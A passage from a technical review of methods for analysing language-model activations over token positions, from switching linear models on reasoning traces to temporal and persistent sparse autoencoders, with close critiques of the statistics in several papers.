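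The cycle has eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$, which correspond to a period of four tokens without decay. In a long stationary series, no eigenvalue can be larger than 1 in magnitude, so a growing mode suggests drift, a massive value or too little data. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the forecast returns to the mean, but the series itself keeps fluctuating because every token brings new variation.

The main danger is fitting the model to one short text. A sentence of 50 tokens has 49 transitions. If the activations have 3,072 channels, some matrix $A$ will almost always reproduce all 49 exactly, even after the tokens are shuffled, so a perfect fit is not evidence of dynamics. The fit is informative only if the matrix also predicts other texts, or if the researcher first reduced the data to far fewer dimensions than there are transitions.

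Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, applied dynamic mode decomposition to single input texts of 15 to 100 tokens, with token position as the time axis. They analyzed the outputs of one layer's feed-forward block, which are added to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. They fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to classify product reviews, hate speech and fake news. Before fitting, they subtracted the vector that the prompt template produces without any input text. They then scored each token by how far its vector had moved from the previous token's along the five leading modes, and treated high-scoring tokens as the most important for the classification.

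Joshi and colleagues compared these tokens with a list of important words from GPT-4.1. The method found 64 to 76% of the listed words. Principal components, which ignore token order, found 60 to 74% under the same scoring rule. In individual comparisons, dynamic modes scored between 7 points higher and 2 points lower than principal components. The dynamic method was also the best of four variants for each setting. For the reviews, the score counts the top 20 tokens, so choosing tokens at random would find an average of about 44% of the words in texts of 28, 55 and 85 tokens.

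The list contains the words GPT-4.1 picked as important, but the classifier may have relied on others. A second, more direct test blanks out the top tokens and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls. According to the paper, the dynamic method ranks first or second throughout. In the paper's table of accuracy drops, however, the method comes last of three in four of the nine comparisons, and principal components beat it in seven. The modes pick out content words, but these results give no evidence that using token order helps.

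### Switching between several matrices

A single matrix cannot describe a series that follows different rules at different times. A switching linear model adds a discrete hidden state, the regime $s_t$, which takes one of $K$ values. Each regime has its own matrix, offset and noise covariance:

$$P(s_{t+1}=j\mid s_t=i)=T_{ij},\qquad z_{t+1}=A_k z_t+b_k+\varepsilon_{t+1}\ \text{ with } k=s_{t+1}.$$

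Here $z_t$ is the activation after dimensionality reduction. The model assumes that $K$ is fixed, the noise is Gaussian, and the next regime depends only on the current one, so the text does not affect when a switch happens. If a regime continues with probability $p$ at each step, it lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average.

Nobody observes the regimes, so researchers estimate them together with the matrices, using the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

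1. Start from a rough guess, for example by clustering the data.
2. With the current matrices, compute the probability of each regime at each step. A forward pass collects the evidence from earlier steps and a backward pass the evidence from later ones.
3. Refit each regime's matrix and offset by least squares, weighting every step by the probability that it belongs to that regime. Update the noise covariances from the weighted errors.
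4. Re-estimate $T$ from the expected number of switches between each pair of regimes.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

Suppose a single channel has noise variance 1, and its value is multiplied by 0.9 at each step in regime 1 and by −0.5 in regime 2. The value goes from 2 to 1.5. The predicted value was 1.8 under regime 1 and −1 under regime 2, so if both regimes were equally likely beforehand, regime 1 now has probability 0.96. If instead the series was in regime 2 one step earlier and regimes continue with probability 0.8, regime 1 has probability 0.84.

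The algorithm can stop at a suboptimal solution, and it always returns $K$ regimes, whether or not the data contain any. Researchers usually choose $K$ with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the likelihood against the number of parameters. But extra regimes also improve the likelihood when the noise is merely non-Gaussian.

The probability of staying in a regime can be impossible to determine if the number of regimes, $K$, is too large. For example, if the data follow one rule throughout, a model with two regimes that have identical matrices fits equally well whether it never switches between them or switches at every other step. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*.

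Step 2 also uses later data, which can make a model look more predictive than it is. If each value in a series is independently 2 or −2 at random, plus noise with variance 1, past values don't help predict the next one. But if one infers the regime from the new value and then "predicts" that value from the regime, the model appears to explain 81% of the variance. A fair forecast can use only regime probabilities computed from earlier steps.

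### Regimes in reasoning traces

Two studies fitted switching models to step-by-step reasoning traces from language models, treating each sentence as one step. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the last layer's activation at each sentence boundary in eight language models. They present the series as a continuous-time process, but they fitted a discrete-time model that advances one sentence at a time. They kept 40 principal components, which contain about half the variance, and chose four regimes because the errors of a single linear model formed clusters.

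A single linear model explained 51% of the variance of the next activation, and the switching model explained about 68% on held-out traces. Another table in the paper gives 58% for one regime and 74% for the switching model in the same 40 dimensions, so the gain is 16 or 17 points either way. However, Carson and Reisizadeh define their regime probabilities as depending only on the past but say they computed them using both forward and backward passes. If the backward pass let in information from later sentences, the reported gain is too large.

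The evidence for four regimes of reasoning has other weaknesses. About 9,800 traces gave about 40,000 transitions, an average of only four per trace, which is hardly enough to show that a regime persists. The clustering ignored the order of the sentences, and the paper has no control with shuffled sentences. The clustering also seems to have pooled several models, so the clusters could reflect differences between them. Those differences are large. A switching model fitted to Llama 2 70B on mathematics problems explained 73% of the variance in that model but 48% in Mistral 7B on the same problems. Llama and Mistral also have different numbers of channels, and the paper does not explain how it matched them.

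Harrasse and colleagues ran that control. They compared four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained for reasoning. Three of the reasoning models are distilled, meaning they were trained on the traces of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. An encoder reduced the activation at the last token of every sentence to a few dimensions. The encoder was trained to place neighbouring sentences close together and distant ones far apart.

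On two sets of mathematics problems, the switching model explained 4 to 12 percentage points more variance than a single linear model in all twelve cases. The gain was smaller for the reasoning model than for its base model in all six comparisons on the same problem set. One would expect a larger gain for reasoning models if their activations were more strongly organised into regimes.

After Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the encoded sentences within each trace and refitted the model, the switching model explained 5 to 44 points less than the linear one. The regimes therefore depend on sentence order. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A switching model includes the linear one as a special case and should at worst match it, so overfitting or wrongly assigned regimes must account for part of the loss. Regimes inferred from the sentences they were meant to predict would probably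 have produced a gain even on shuffled data, so the loss suggests that they were not inferred this way.

Shuffling also shortened the runs. In the Qwen 14B reasoning model, the average run on grade-school problems fell from 8.0 to 3.0 sentences, and in its base model from 3.2 to 2.0. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, shuffling shrank the reasoning model's lead over its base every time and reversed it in six. But some runs occur by chance even in a random order. If regime $k$ covers a share $\pi_k$ of the sentences, the average run in a random order is $1/(1-\sum_k\pi_k^2)$ sentences. The base Llama model still averaged 4.6 after shuffling, as would happen if a single regime covered about 88% of the sentences. A long average run can therefore simply mean that one regime is very common.

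### Are the regimes more persistent?

According to the paper's title, training for reasoning makes the regimes persistent. Its main comparison supports this for some models. The table lists the base model's value before the reasoning model's. The last column is the probability of staying in the same regime minus $1/K$, where $K$ is the effective number of regimes.

| Models | Effective number of regimes | Probability of staying | Distance of transitions from uniform | Staying minus chance |
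|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

The probability of staying rises clearly in Llama 8B, where the average run would lengthen from 3.3 to 5.6 sentences. It rises a little in the 32B pair and barely changes in the two smaller Qwen pairs. Harrasse and colleagues therefore put more weight on the distance from uniform, which rises in all four pairs. They take this rise as a sign that transitions between regimes are more differentiated.

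This distance never differs from the last column by more than about 0.02. If staying is the only transition more likely than $1/K$, the distance from uniform equals the probability of staying minus $1/K$. The rise in Qwen 14B therefore comes from the larger number of regimes, which lowers the chance level, rather than from a richer pattern of moves between them. There may be more regimes because reasoning models tend to write longer traces, and the selection criterion can support more regimes when there is more data.

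Comparing models with the same number of regimes avoids this problem. With five regimes for every model, the probability of staying in the same regime was higher in the reasoning model in all 12 combinations, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.66. It remained higher in all 12 when the encoder was no longer trained to favour neighbouring sentences. These results support the title better than the main comparison does. However, when Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama 8B on 100,000 reasoning traces themselves, the probability of staying fell. They also used the models' last layers in the main comparison, although they advise against this in their appendix because the coming output dominates those layers.

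The most important gap is that each model read its own trace, so longer runs could mean that reasoning models write longer stretches of calculation or checking. The regimes partly follow the wording. In Qwen 1.5B, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that express uncertainty and 68% of those that check earlier work. Harrasse and colleagues compared only problems that both models solved, but the texts still differed. Running both models on the same traces would separate a change in the activations from a change in the writing.

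Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewards for whole solutions make a model stick to one strategy. This explanation fits the three distilled models poorly, because they learned by imitation.

### Swapping labels and changing the network

Harrasse and colleagues describe two experiments as causal. In the first, they randomly reassigned the fitted matrices to the regimes and found that predictions got worse. This changes the statistical model but not the language model. The algorithm chose each matrix to fit the steps of its own regime, so another regime's matrix will normally fit those steps less well. The experiment confirms that the matrices differ, but it doesn't show that the regimes affect the language model's computation.

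The second experiment does change the network. While a base model was writing, the authors added a vector to its activation every 20 tokens to push it towards the regime most likely to come next in the reasoning model. They tested this on problems where the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the added vectors, it solved 22 to 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts. The paper compares this with a baseline of zero.

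That baseline is too low. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts. If solution rates across problems were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the unmodified model would solve 47% of the selected problems when given eight more attempts. Real problem sets may contain more problems the model has almost no chance of solving, so some of the improvement may be genuine. Eight new attempts without the vectors would be the right baseline, and testing vectors of the same length in random directions would show whether the regimes matter.

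The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. The vectors were added at the last layer of each model, which is layer 27 in Qwen 1.5B and layer 31 in Llama 8B. No attention follows, so a vector can directly affect only the choice of the next token, and it can affect later reasoning only through the generated text.

Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to select promising partial solutions, with a score that penalised time spent in regimes associated with wrong answers. This method beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The score had several other components, so it is unclear how much the regimes contributed. Even if the regimes help predict errors, they may not help cause them.

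### Measures from brain research

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, used two measures from research on electrical brain recordings (EEG) rather than fitting a model of the dynamics. They treated each generated token as a time step. GPT-2 medium generated 256 tokens per trial, and they recorded 32 randomly chosen channels from each of four blocks, 128 in all. They ran 15 trials in each of five conditions: explaining or reasoning, repeating a phrase, sampling at high temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more common), and reasoning with each of two kinds of damage to the network.

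The first measure is the Hurst exponent. To estimate it, one takes the running total of a channel's centred values, divides it into windows, subtracts a straight-line fit from each window and measures the remaining fluctuation. The exponent is the slope of log fluctuation against log window length. Independent values give 0.5 for long windows, and higher exponents indicate persistence. The windows here had only 4 to 32 tokens, for which independent values give about 0.57. The five conditions averaged between 0.67 and 0.72, which suggests some persistence, but windows this short cannot distinguish long-range dependence from similarity between nearby tokens.

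The second measure, metastability, concerns whether channels rise and fall together. The authors filtered each channel to keep cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens and computed its phase $\theta_i(t)$, its place in the current cycle. The synchrony at each token is

$$R(t)=\frac{1}{128}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{128}e^{i\theta_i(t)}\right|,$$

which is 1 when all phases agree. Metastability is the standard deviation of $R(t)$ over a trial. It lay between 0.039 and 0.041 in every condition. If the 128 phases were random and unrelated, the standard deviation would be

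$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi/4}{128}}\approx0.041.$$

The measured values therefore give no evidence that the channels coordinate at all.

Ugail and Howard combined the two measures into one index. Reasoning scored highest, significantly above high-temperature sampling, but its differences from repetition and from the damaged networks were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The published statistics are hard to reconcile. The means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a $t$ value of about 7.9, whereas the paper reports 2.48.

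The damaged networks were altered in blocks 20 to 23, but the recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Later blocks can affect earlier ones only through the tokens the model generates, so the intact and damaged networks would have produced identical recordings if they had processed the same text. Any difference between the recordings therefore comes from the text, as the authors partly acknowledge when they attribute one such result to altered tokens. At most, the study shows that different kinds of generated text can produce different activation statistics in the early blocks.

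### Each token is an input

An autonomous model predicts a series from its own past alone. That suits a pendulum, but an activation starts from the embedding of a token that the previous activation does not contain. A more suitable linear model includes this input:

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,u_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $u_{t+1}$ is the embedding of the new token. If $x_t$ improves the prediction only slightly once the model has $u_{t+1}$, the apparent dynamics come mostly from regularities in the text. Steps of a sentence reduce the influence of single words, since most sentences end with similar punctuation. But a whole sentence of new input then arrives between one activation and the next.

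In their second experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation at chosen points in traces of about 50 sentences. A model with three regimes reproduced the resulting rapid shifts towards false claims, but only when they added a displacement at each insertion in their simulations. The model's regimes switch with fixed probabilities, so it has no way to represent the inserted text by itself.

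The objection is weaker when a transformer's input is its own output. The transformer and its sampling procedure then form a closed loop, in which the random choice of tokens is the noise. An autonomous model can describe this loop, but it omits any information in the context that the latest activation at the modeled layer does not retain.

### Belief states

A small example shows the result of fitting an autonomous model to an input-driven series. Suppose a hidden process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits one of two symbols, the first with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. An observer who sees only the symbols can track the probability that the process is in state A. This probability is called the observer's belief.

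Let the belief be 0.5 when the first symbol arrives. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.727.$$

The process may then change state, so the belief about the next step is $0.9\times0.727+0.1\times0.273\approx0.682$. If the second symbol had arrived instead, this belief would be 0.278. The same starting belief therefore leads to very different values depending on the input.

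An autoregression on the belief alone can predict only the average of the two, weighted by how likely each symbol is. For a current belief $b$, that average is

$$0.1+0.8\,b.$$

The eigenvalue is 0.8, which is also the second eigenvalue of the hidden process's table of switching probabilities, so the autoregression recovers a real property of the text's source. The lag-one autocorrelation is also 0.8, and the autoregression explains 64% of the variance. Anyone who knows the symbol can predict the next belief exactly, so the remaining 36% is not noise in the observer's reasoning.

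A switching model would do better with two regimes, one for each symbol, since each symbol has its own update rule. The inferred regime would then mostly show which symbol came last. It would stay the same from one step to the next with probability 0.605, the chance that a symbol repeats, while the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9. A switching model may therefore fit well even if its regimes match neither the hidden states of the source nor any lasting mode of the observer.

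Shai and colleagues found evidence that transformers represent such beliefs. They trained small models on sequences from hidden processes that they had specified, so they could calculate the correct belief after every token. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that different sequences produce can form a fractal pattern. A linear regression from the activations to the beliefs reproduced this pattern.

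In the two-state example, such a regression would prove little. The probability that the next symbol is the first one equals $0.3+0.5\,b$, so any model that predicts the next symbol well has to encode the belief in some form. A stronger test requires a process in which different beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues included such a process and still recovered the beliefs, although the information was spread over the activations of several layers.

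A transformer cannot update one stored belief at every token as the observer does, but it could approximate the result by adding up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. In the example, the first symbol alone raises a belief of 0.5 by 0.182 and the second symbol alone lowers it by 0.222. If each contribution shrinks by a factor of 0.8 for every later token, the first symbol followed by the second gives

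$$0.5+0.8\times0.182-0.222\approx0.42.$$

The exact answer is 0.40. One attention layer could compute a weighted sum like this, and later layers could correct the error.

Nobody knows the hidden process that generates natural text, so researchers cannot calculate the correct beliefs to compare with the activations. They can still check whether a fitted regime reflects more than the latest token or sentence by giving the switching model that token or sentence as an input and seeing which regimes remain.

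## Sparse autoencoders that use token order

A switching model sorts activations into a few regimes. An SAE gives a finer description, but its standard training ignores token order. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 take token order into account. They differ in whether slow features result from the training objective or can emerge without it, which affects what we can infer about the language model from their results.

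### The independence argument

Lubana and colleagues argue that standard SAEs rest on an assumption that language violates. Their argument has four steps:

1. The training objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty $\lambda R(z_t)$ for each token. No term involves two tokens at once.
2. Such an objective can be read as Bayesian estimation. Minimising it gives the most probable codes if the squared error is a negative log-likelihood and the penalty is a negative log prior.
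3. A sum of log priors corresponds to a product of priors,
$$P(z_1,\ldots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)},$$
so under this prior the codes of different tokens are independent and identically distributed.
4. The number of active entries then has the same distribution at every position. If later activations contain more concepts, as Lubana and colleagues infer from their rising effective rank, a fixed budget of active entries will eventually be too small.

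The first three steps hold for the usual penalties and for TopK SAEs, which keep exactly $K$ entries per token. They apply less well to BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest entries across a whole batch and so fix only the average number per token. For example, an average of 20 allows 10 active entries per token in the first half of each text and 30 in the second.

The fourth step is the weakest. Effective rank measures how many directions many texts occupy together at one position, not how many are active in any one text. For example, if every activation lies along a single direction, chosen from 10 perpendicular ones at the start of a text and from 100 later on, the effective rank rises from 10 to 100, but each token still needs only one active entry.

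Lubana and colleagues also prove that if the activations lie on a surface that locally needs more coordinates than the SAE has active entries, an accurate SAE must use different entries for activations that are very close together. For example, the multiples of one dictionary direction form a line, so an SAE with one active entry cannot cover even a small disc without switching between entries. They link this to feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several features. The theorem does not involve time, and its condition may not hold. Two of the methods below use 20 active entries, which is more than the estimated local dimension for the tokens of one text (about 10) but less than the estimate across texts (about 40).

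### Why ordinary features can persist

Codes can be dependent even under an independent prior. A penalty on absolute values gives the activity patterns 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0, 0, 0 and 4.5, 0, 4.5, 0, 4.5, 0 the same prior probability because their sums are equal. This prior neither favors nor penalizes runs, so which pattern appears depends on the activations. With a single dictionary direction and $\lambda=1$, the best activity is the projection minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative, so projections of 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 give the first pattern.

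A sparse autoencoder that encodes tokens one at a time still receives context, because each activation already depends on all the tokens before it. Cagnetta and Acevedo showed with a shuffling test that ordinary features persist across tokens in Gemma 2 2B.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* adds a test of whether this persistence extends beyond single sentences. Let $y_t$ be the projection of the activation at $t$ onto a feature's direction. The feature's persistence at lag $\tau$ is

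$$R(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[y_{t+\tau}\mid\text{active at }t]-\mathbb{E}[y_t]}{\mathbb{E}[y_t\mid\text{active at }t]-\mathbb{E}[y_t]}.$$

If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active, and 2 ten tokens later, then $R(10)=0.25$. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, $R$ fell more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. Both kinds of text contain intact sentences, so the difference must come from continuity between sentences.

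Another experiment in the same paper supports a weaker version of the independence argument. It added the feature activity from a fixed number of tokens earlier to each reconstruction, with one fitted weight per feature. This removed part of the remaining error on held-out text, but only when the earlier activity came from the same document. Ordinary SAEs therefore miss some persistent information, probably because they can use only a limited number of features per token and the training objective doesn't reward capturing signals that last. A weak signal that lasts for many tokens can then be left out at each one in favor of stronger signals.

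### Temporal Feature Analysis

The alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, gives each activation two codes that share a dictionary $D$:

$$x_t\approx D\big(z^{\text{pred}}_t+z^{\text{new}}_t\big).$$

The method works as follows:

1. Multiply each activation by the transposed dictionary and set negative results to zero. This gives every token a provisional code.
2. Use attention to compare the current token's provisional code with those of earlier tokens. The resulting weighted average of the past is the predictable code.
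3. Subtract $Dz^{\text{pred}}_t$ from the activation and encode the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step. This gives the new code.
4. Train the dictionary and the attention weights together to minimise
$$\frac1T\sum_t\Big(\big\lVert x_t-D(z^{\text{pred}}_t+z^{\text{new}}_t)\big\rVert^2+\lambda R(z^{\text{new}}_t)\Big).$$

The penalty applies only to the new code, so the independence assumption now covers only the part of the activation that past activations do not supply. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for this part too. The predictable code is not a forecast from past activations alone, because the current activation helps determine the weights.

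Lubana and colleagues trained the method and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile. The table gives results for stories, web text and code, in that order:

| | Normalised error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.20, 0.19, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.69, 0.65 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152, 0.139, 0.149 | 0.72, 0.79, 0.75 |
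| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.139, 0.139, 0.152 | 0.73, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Predictable code only, trained alone | 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.40, 0.33 |

Temporal Feature Analysis matches the best ordinary SAE, but it has an advantage because its predictable code has no limit on active entries and uses about 2,000 dictionary entries. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its own method reconstructs activations more accurately at an equal budget. It also reports that the attention module has about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,000 entries, a large fraction of the size of Gemma 2 2B.

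Training also sometimes fails because the new code does all of the reconstruction and the predictable code contributes nothing. This happened often in Llama 3.1 8B until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part never became the larger one. They suggest that deep layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need.

### A large norm with little variance

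In the trained model, the predictable part accounted for 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's norm but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance. The new part accounted for 20 to 26% of the norm and explained 64 to 66% of the variance.

These figures are compatible because a constant adds to the norm but not to the variance. Suppose every activation has the form $(10, s, f)$, where $s$ is 1 or −1 and changes slowly, while $f$ is 2.5 or −2.5 and changes at random. The predictable part $(10, s, 0)$ has length 10.05 and the new part $(0, 0, f)$ has length 2.5, so the predictable part accounts for 80% of the sum of the two lengths. But the variance is 1 for $s$ and 6.25 for $f$, so the predictable part explains only 14% of the total variance.

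Something similar probably happens in Gemma. In the published equations, the decoder has no separate term for the mean activation. An average over earlier tokens reproduces anything that all tokens share, and the penalty doesn't apply to that average. The large norm is therefore weak evidence that context determines most of what an activation represents.

When the two codes are trained together, the new code evidently also captures some information that could have been predicted from earlier tokens. The predictable code explained more than twice as much of the variance when trained alone as it did in the full model.

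### Slow codes, events and garden paths

Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slow and fast parts by frequency and compared each part with the codes. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between all pairs of tokens under two representations and is 1 if the two sets of similarities match up to scale. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part. The new code scored 0.19 and 0.75, and ordinary SAEs scored about 0.35 and 0.54.

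A weighted average over past tokens tends to change slowly whatever the text contains. Even if codes were independent from token to token, an unweighted average of the latest 20 would have a correlation of 0.95 with the average one token later, because the two share 19 codes. A running mean of an ordinary SAE's codes would therefore be a fairer baseline than the codes themselves.

The same problem affects the test on event boundaries. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and labelled the events. Predictable codes were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events, while the new codes and the ordinary SAE codes generally showed little similarity. But tokens from the same event are also closer together. If a code has autocorrelation $0.9^\tau$ and the text is cut every 30 tokens regardless of content, the average similarity is 0.42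 within a segment and 0.09 between adjacent segments. Comparing same-event and different-event pairs at equal lags would remove this effect. The similarity maps of individual stories are better evidence, because they show blocks that line up with events, whereas a merely smooth code would show a band along the diagonal.

Garden-path sentences lead readers towards a wrong parse. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, although "the old man" at first looks like the subject. Lubana and colleagues used 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous variants, such as "The sailors man the boat", and averaged the codes over each subject, verb and object phrase. The similarities between phrases were nearly the same in both versions for the predictable code, but varied strongly for the other codes. Clustering the predictable codes of single sentences also grouped the words by the correct parse. Lubana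 and colleagues conclude that the predictable code captures this parse.

The causal mask makes this conclusion doubtful. At "man", the model has processed only "The old man", so no code for that token can reflect the later words that show it is a verb. The predictable codes for "the boat" are averages over earlier tokens, including "man", which alone could make the verb and the object look similar. A code that barely responds to individual words would also give similar results for both versions of a sentence.

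### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the ordinary encoder, which sees one token at a time, and changed the loss. They reserved 20% of the features for high-level content and minimised

$$\lVert x_t-\hat x_t^{\,\text{high}}\rVert^2+\lVert x_t-\hat x_t^{\,\text{all}}\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{contr}}.$$

Here $\hat x_t^{\,\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone and $\hat x_t^{\,\text{all}}$ the one from all features. The first two terms come from Matryoshka SAEs, which also train a small group of features to reconstruct the activation on its own. The contrastive term uses a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens. Let $s_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$ and that of the earlier token in pair $k$. Then

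$$L_{\text{contr}}=-\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}\;+\;\text{the same with the two tokens' roles exchanged}.$$

For a batch of two pairs with similarity 0.9 within pairs and 0.1 between them, the sum shown is 0.37. If the high-level code were constant, all similarities would be 1 and the sum would be 0.69. Minimizing this term therefore requires a token's features to be more similar to its neighbour's than to those of tokens from other passages, rather than the same everywhere.

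Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 features, 20 of them active per token, on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile. In Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than a BatchTopK SAE. They measured smoothness by the largest change in each feature's activity between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower values are smoother. The Temporal SAE's high-level group scored 0.10, against 0.15 for the corresponding group in the Matryoshka SAE, but its low-level group scored 0.15, against 0.12. Its whole dictionary scored 0.13, the same as the BatchTopK SAE. The loss therefore seems to have sorted smooth features into one group without making the dictionary smoother overall.

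This sorting may not be reliable. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a retrained Temporal SAE gave the same two values for Gemma. For Pythia, its high-level group (0.18) was less smooth than its low-level group (0.11). Bhalla and colleagues had found the opposite, with 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group.

In tests on exam questions, probes identified a question's subject and which question a token came from more accurately with Temporal SAE features than with features from the other SAEs. They identified parts of speech about as well with either. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours, probe accuracy in Pythia fell by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question. The question result is weak evidence of discovery, because the contrastive term trains the features to do almost exactly this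 task of telling passages apart. The subject result is stronger evidence, because the loss also pushes apart passages about the same subject.

If the independence prior were the main cause of feature splitting, this loss should reduce it. In a standard test, concepts were split over 2.19 features on average with this loss and 1.96 with the Matryoshka SAE, with a wide spread in both cases. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as fewer split features, but the average is slightly higher. The method adds modest overhead because training uses each token's neighbour as well, so batches have to be smaller to fit in the same memory.

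### Persistent SAEs

Persistent SAEs, which followed in July 2026, learn a timescale for each feature. The encoder first computes sparse activity $a_{j,t}$ for feature $j$ in the ordinary way. The feature then updates a stored state,

$$h_{j,t}=\lambda_j h_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t},$$

and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Training minimises the reconstruction error with a BatchTopK budget of 20 on $a$. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ can take any value from 0 to 0.999, and no term rewards slowness.

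Slow features can still lower the error because the budget limits the activity, not the states. If a feature with $\lambda=0.9$ is active once, at 20, it contributes 2 to the reconstruction at that token, then 1.8, 1.62 and so on, without using any more of the budget. An ordinary feature would need an active entry at every token to do the same. A high $\lambda$ therefore indicates both that the information lasts and that storing it saves entries. With the decoder limited to 20 states per token, reconstruction remained within the range of ordinary SAEs.

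The training data were passages of 256 tokens from the Pile, with the same two models as for Temporal SAEs:

| Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Smoothness, slow and fast features | Active entries per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.14 for all features | 19.7 |
| Temporal SAE, as retrained | 0.70 | 0.10, 0.15 | 19.9 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.03, 0.18 | 22.6 |

In the Persistent SAE, the "slow" features are the 1% with the highest $\lambda$, and the "fast" features are the half with the lowest. The update rule makes the slow states smooth whatever the text, because with $\lambda=0.97$ a state moves only 3% of the way towards the new activity at each token.

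The values of $\lambda$ are more informative, because training could set them near zero and did so for most features, leaving only a small fraction slow. Across five groups of features sorted by $\lambda$, the groups with higher $\lambda$ also had higher persistence $R(\tau)$. Since $R$ uses the model's own activations and not the SAE's states, the recurrence cannot have created this persistence by smoothing. The persistence may partly reflect offsets that last for a whole text, because the measure subtracts only one overall average. The longest timescales are also uncertain, because at $\lambda=0.999$ a state takes 693 tokens to halve, almost three times the length of a training passage.

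Slow states contain useful information about the context. On exam questions joined end to end, a probe that used the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one whose features were chosen using the subject labels. In records of AI agents at work, slow states still showed that the agent had read a malicious instruction up to 350 tokens earlier, while the accuracy of fast features and ordinary SAEs fell towards chance. But a state with $\lambda=0.999$ keeps 70% of its value over 350 tokens even if the feature is never active again, so the result for agents could reflect the SAE's memory as well as the language model's. The authors expect both to contribute.

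The method adds only one parameter per feature, about 16,000 in total, but its slow features are harder to interpret than its fast ones. A language model's descriptions of Gemma's features predicted their activity with a score of 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones. Slow features were also active relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, so the token at which one becomes active may be of little help in working out what it represents.

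### Chunk-level SAEs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, encode a whole stretch of text at once. They run the language model separately on two neighbouring chunks of a document, A and B, and average the activations in each to get $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. If $g$ stands for the SAE's encoder and decoder together, the main terms of two of their losses are

$$L_{\text{mean}}=\lVert g(\mu_A)-\mu_A\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{cross}}=\tfrac12\Big(\lVert g(\mu_A)-\mu_B\rVert^2+\lVert g(\mu_B)-\mu_A\rVert^2\Big).$$

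Mean-Chunk SAEs reconstruct the average they receive, while Cross-Chunk SAEs predict the average of the neighbouring chunk. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both, but uses only half of its dictionary to predict the neighbour. A small extra term in all three keeps unused features from dying out.

Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with a billion tokens from the Pile in chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Each SAE had 65,536 features and an average of 128 active entries. They compared them with BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs trained on the same tokens:

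| Test | Best chunk-level SAE | Token-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled features that represent a high-level concept | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
| Matching passage among the top five results, with little shared wording | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal) |
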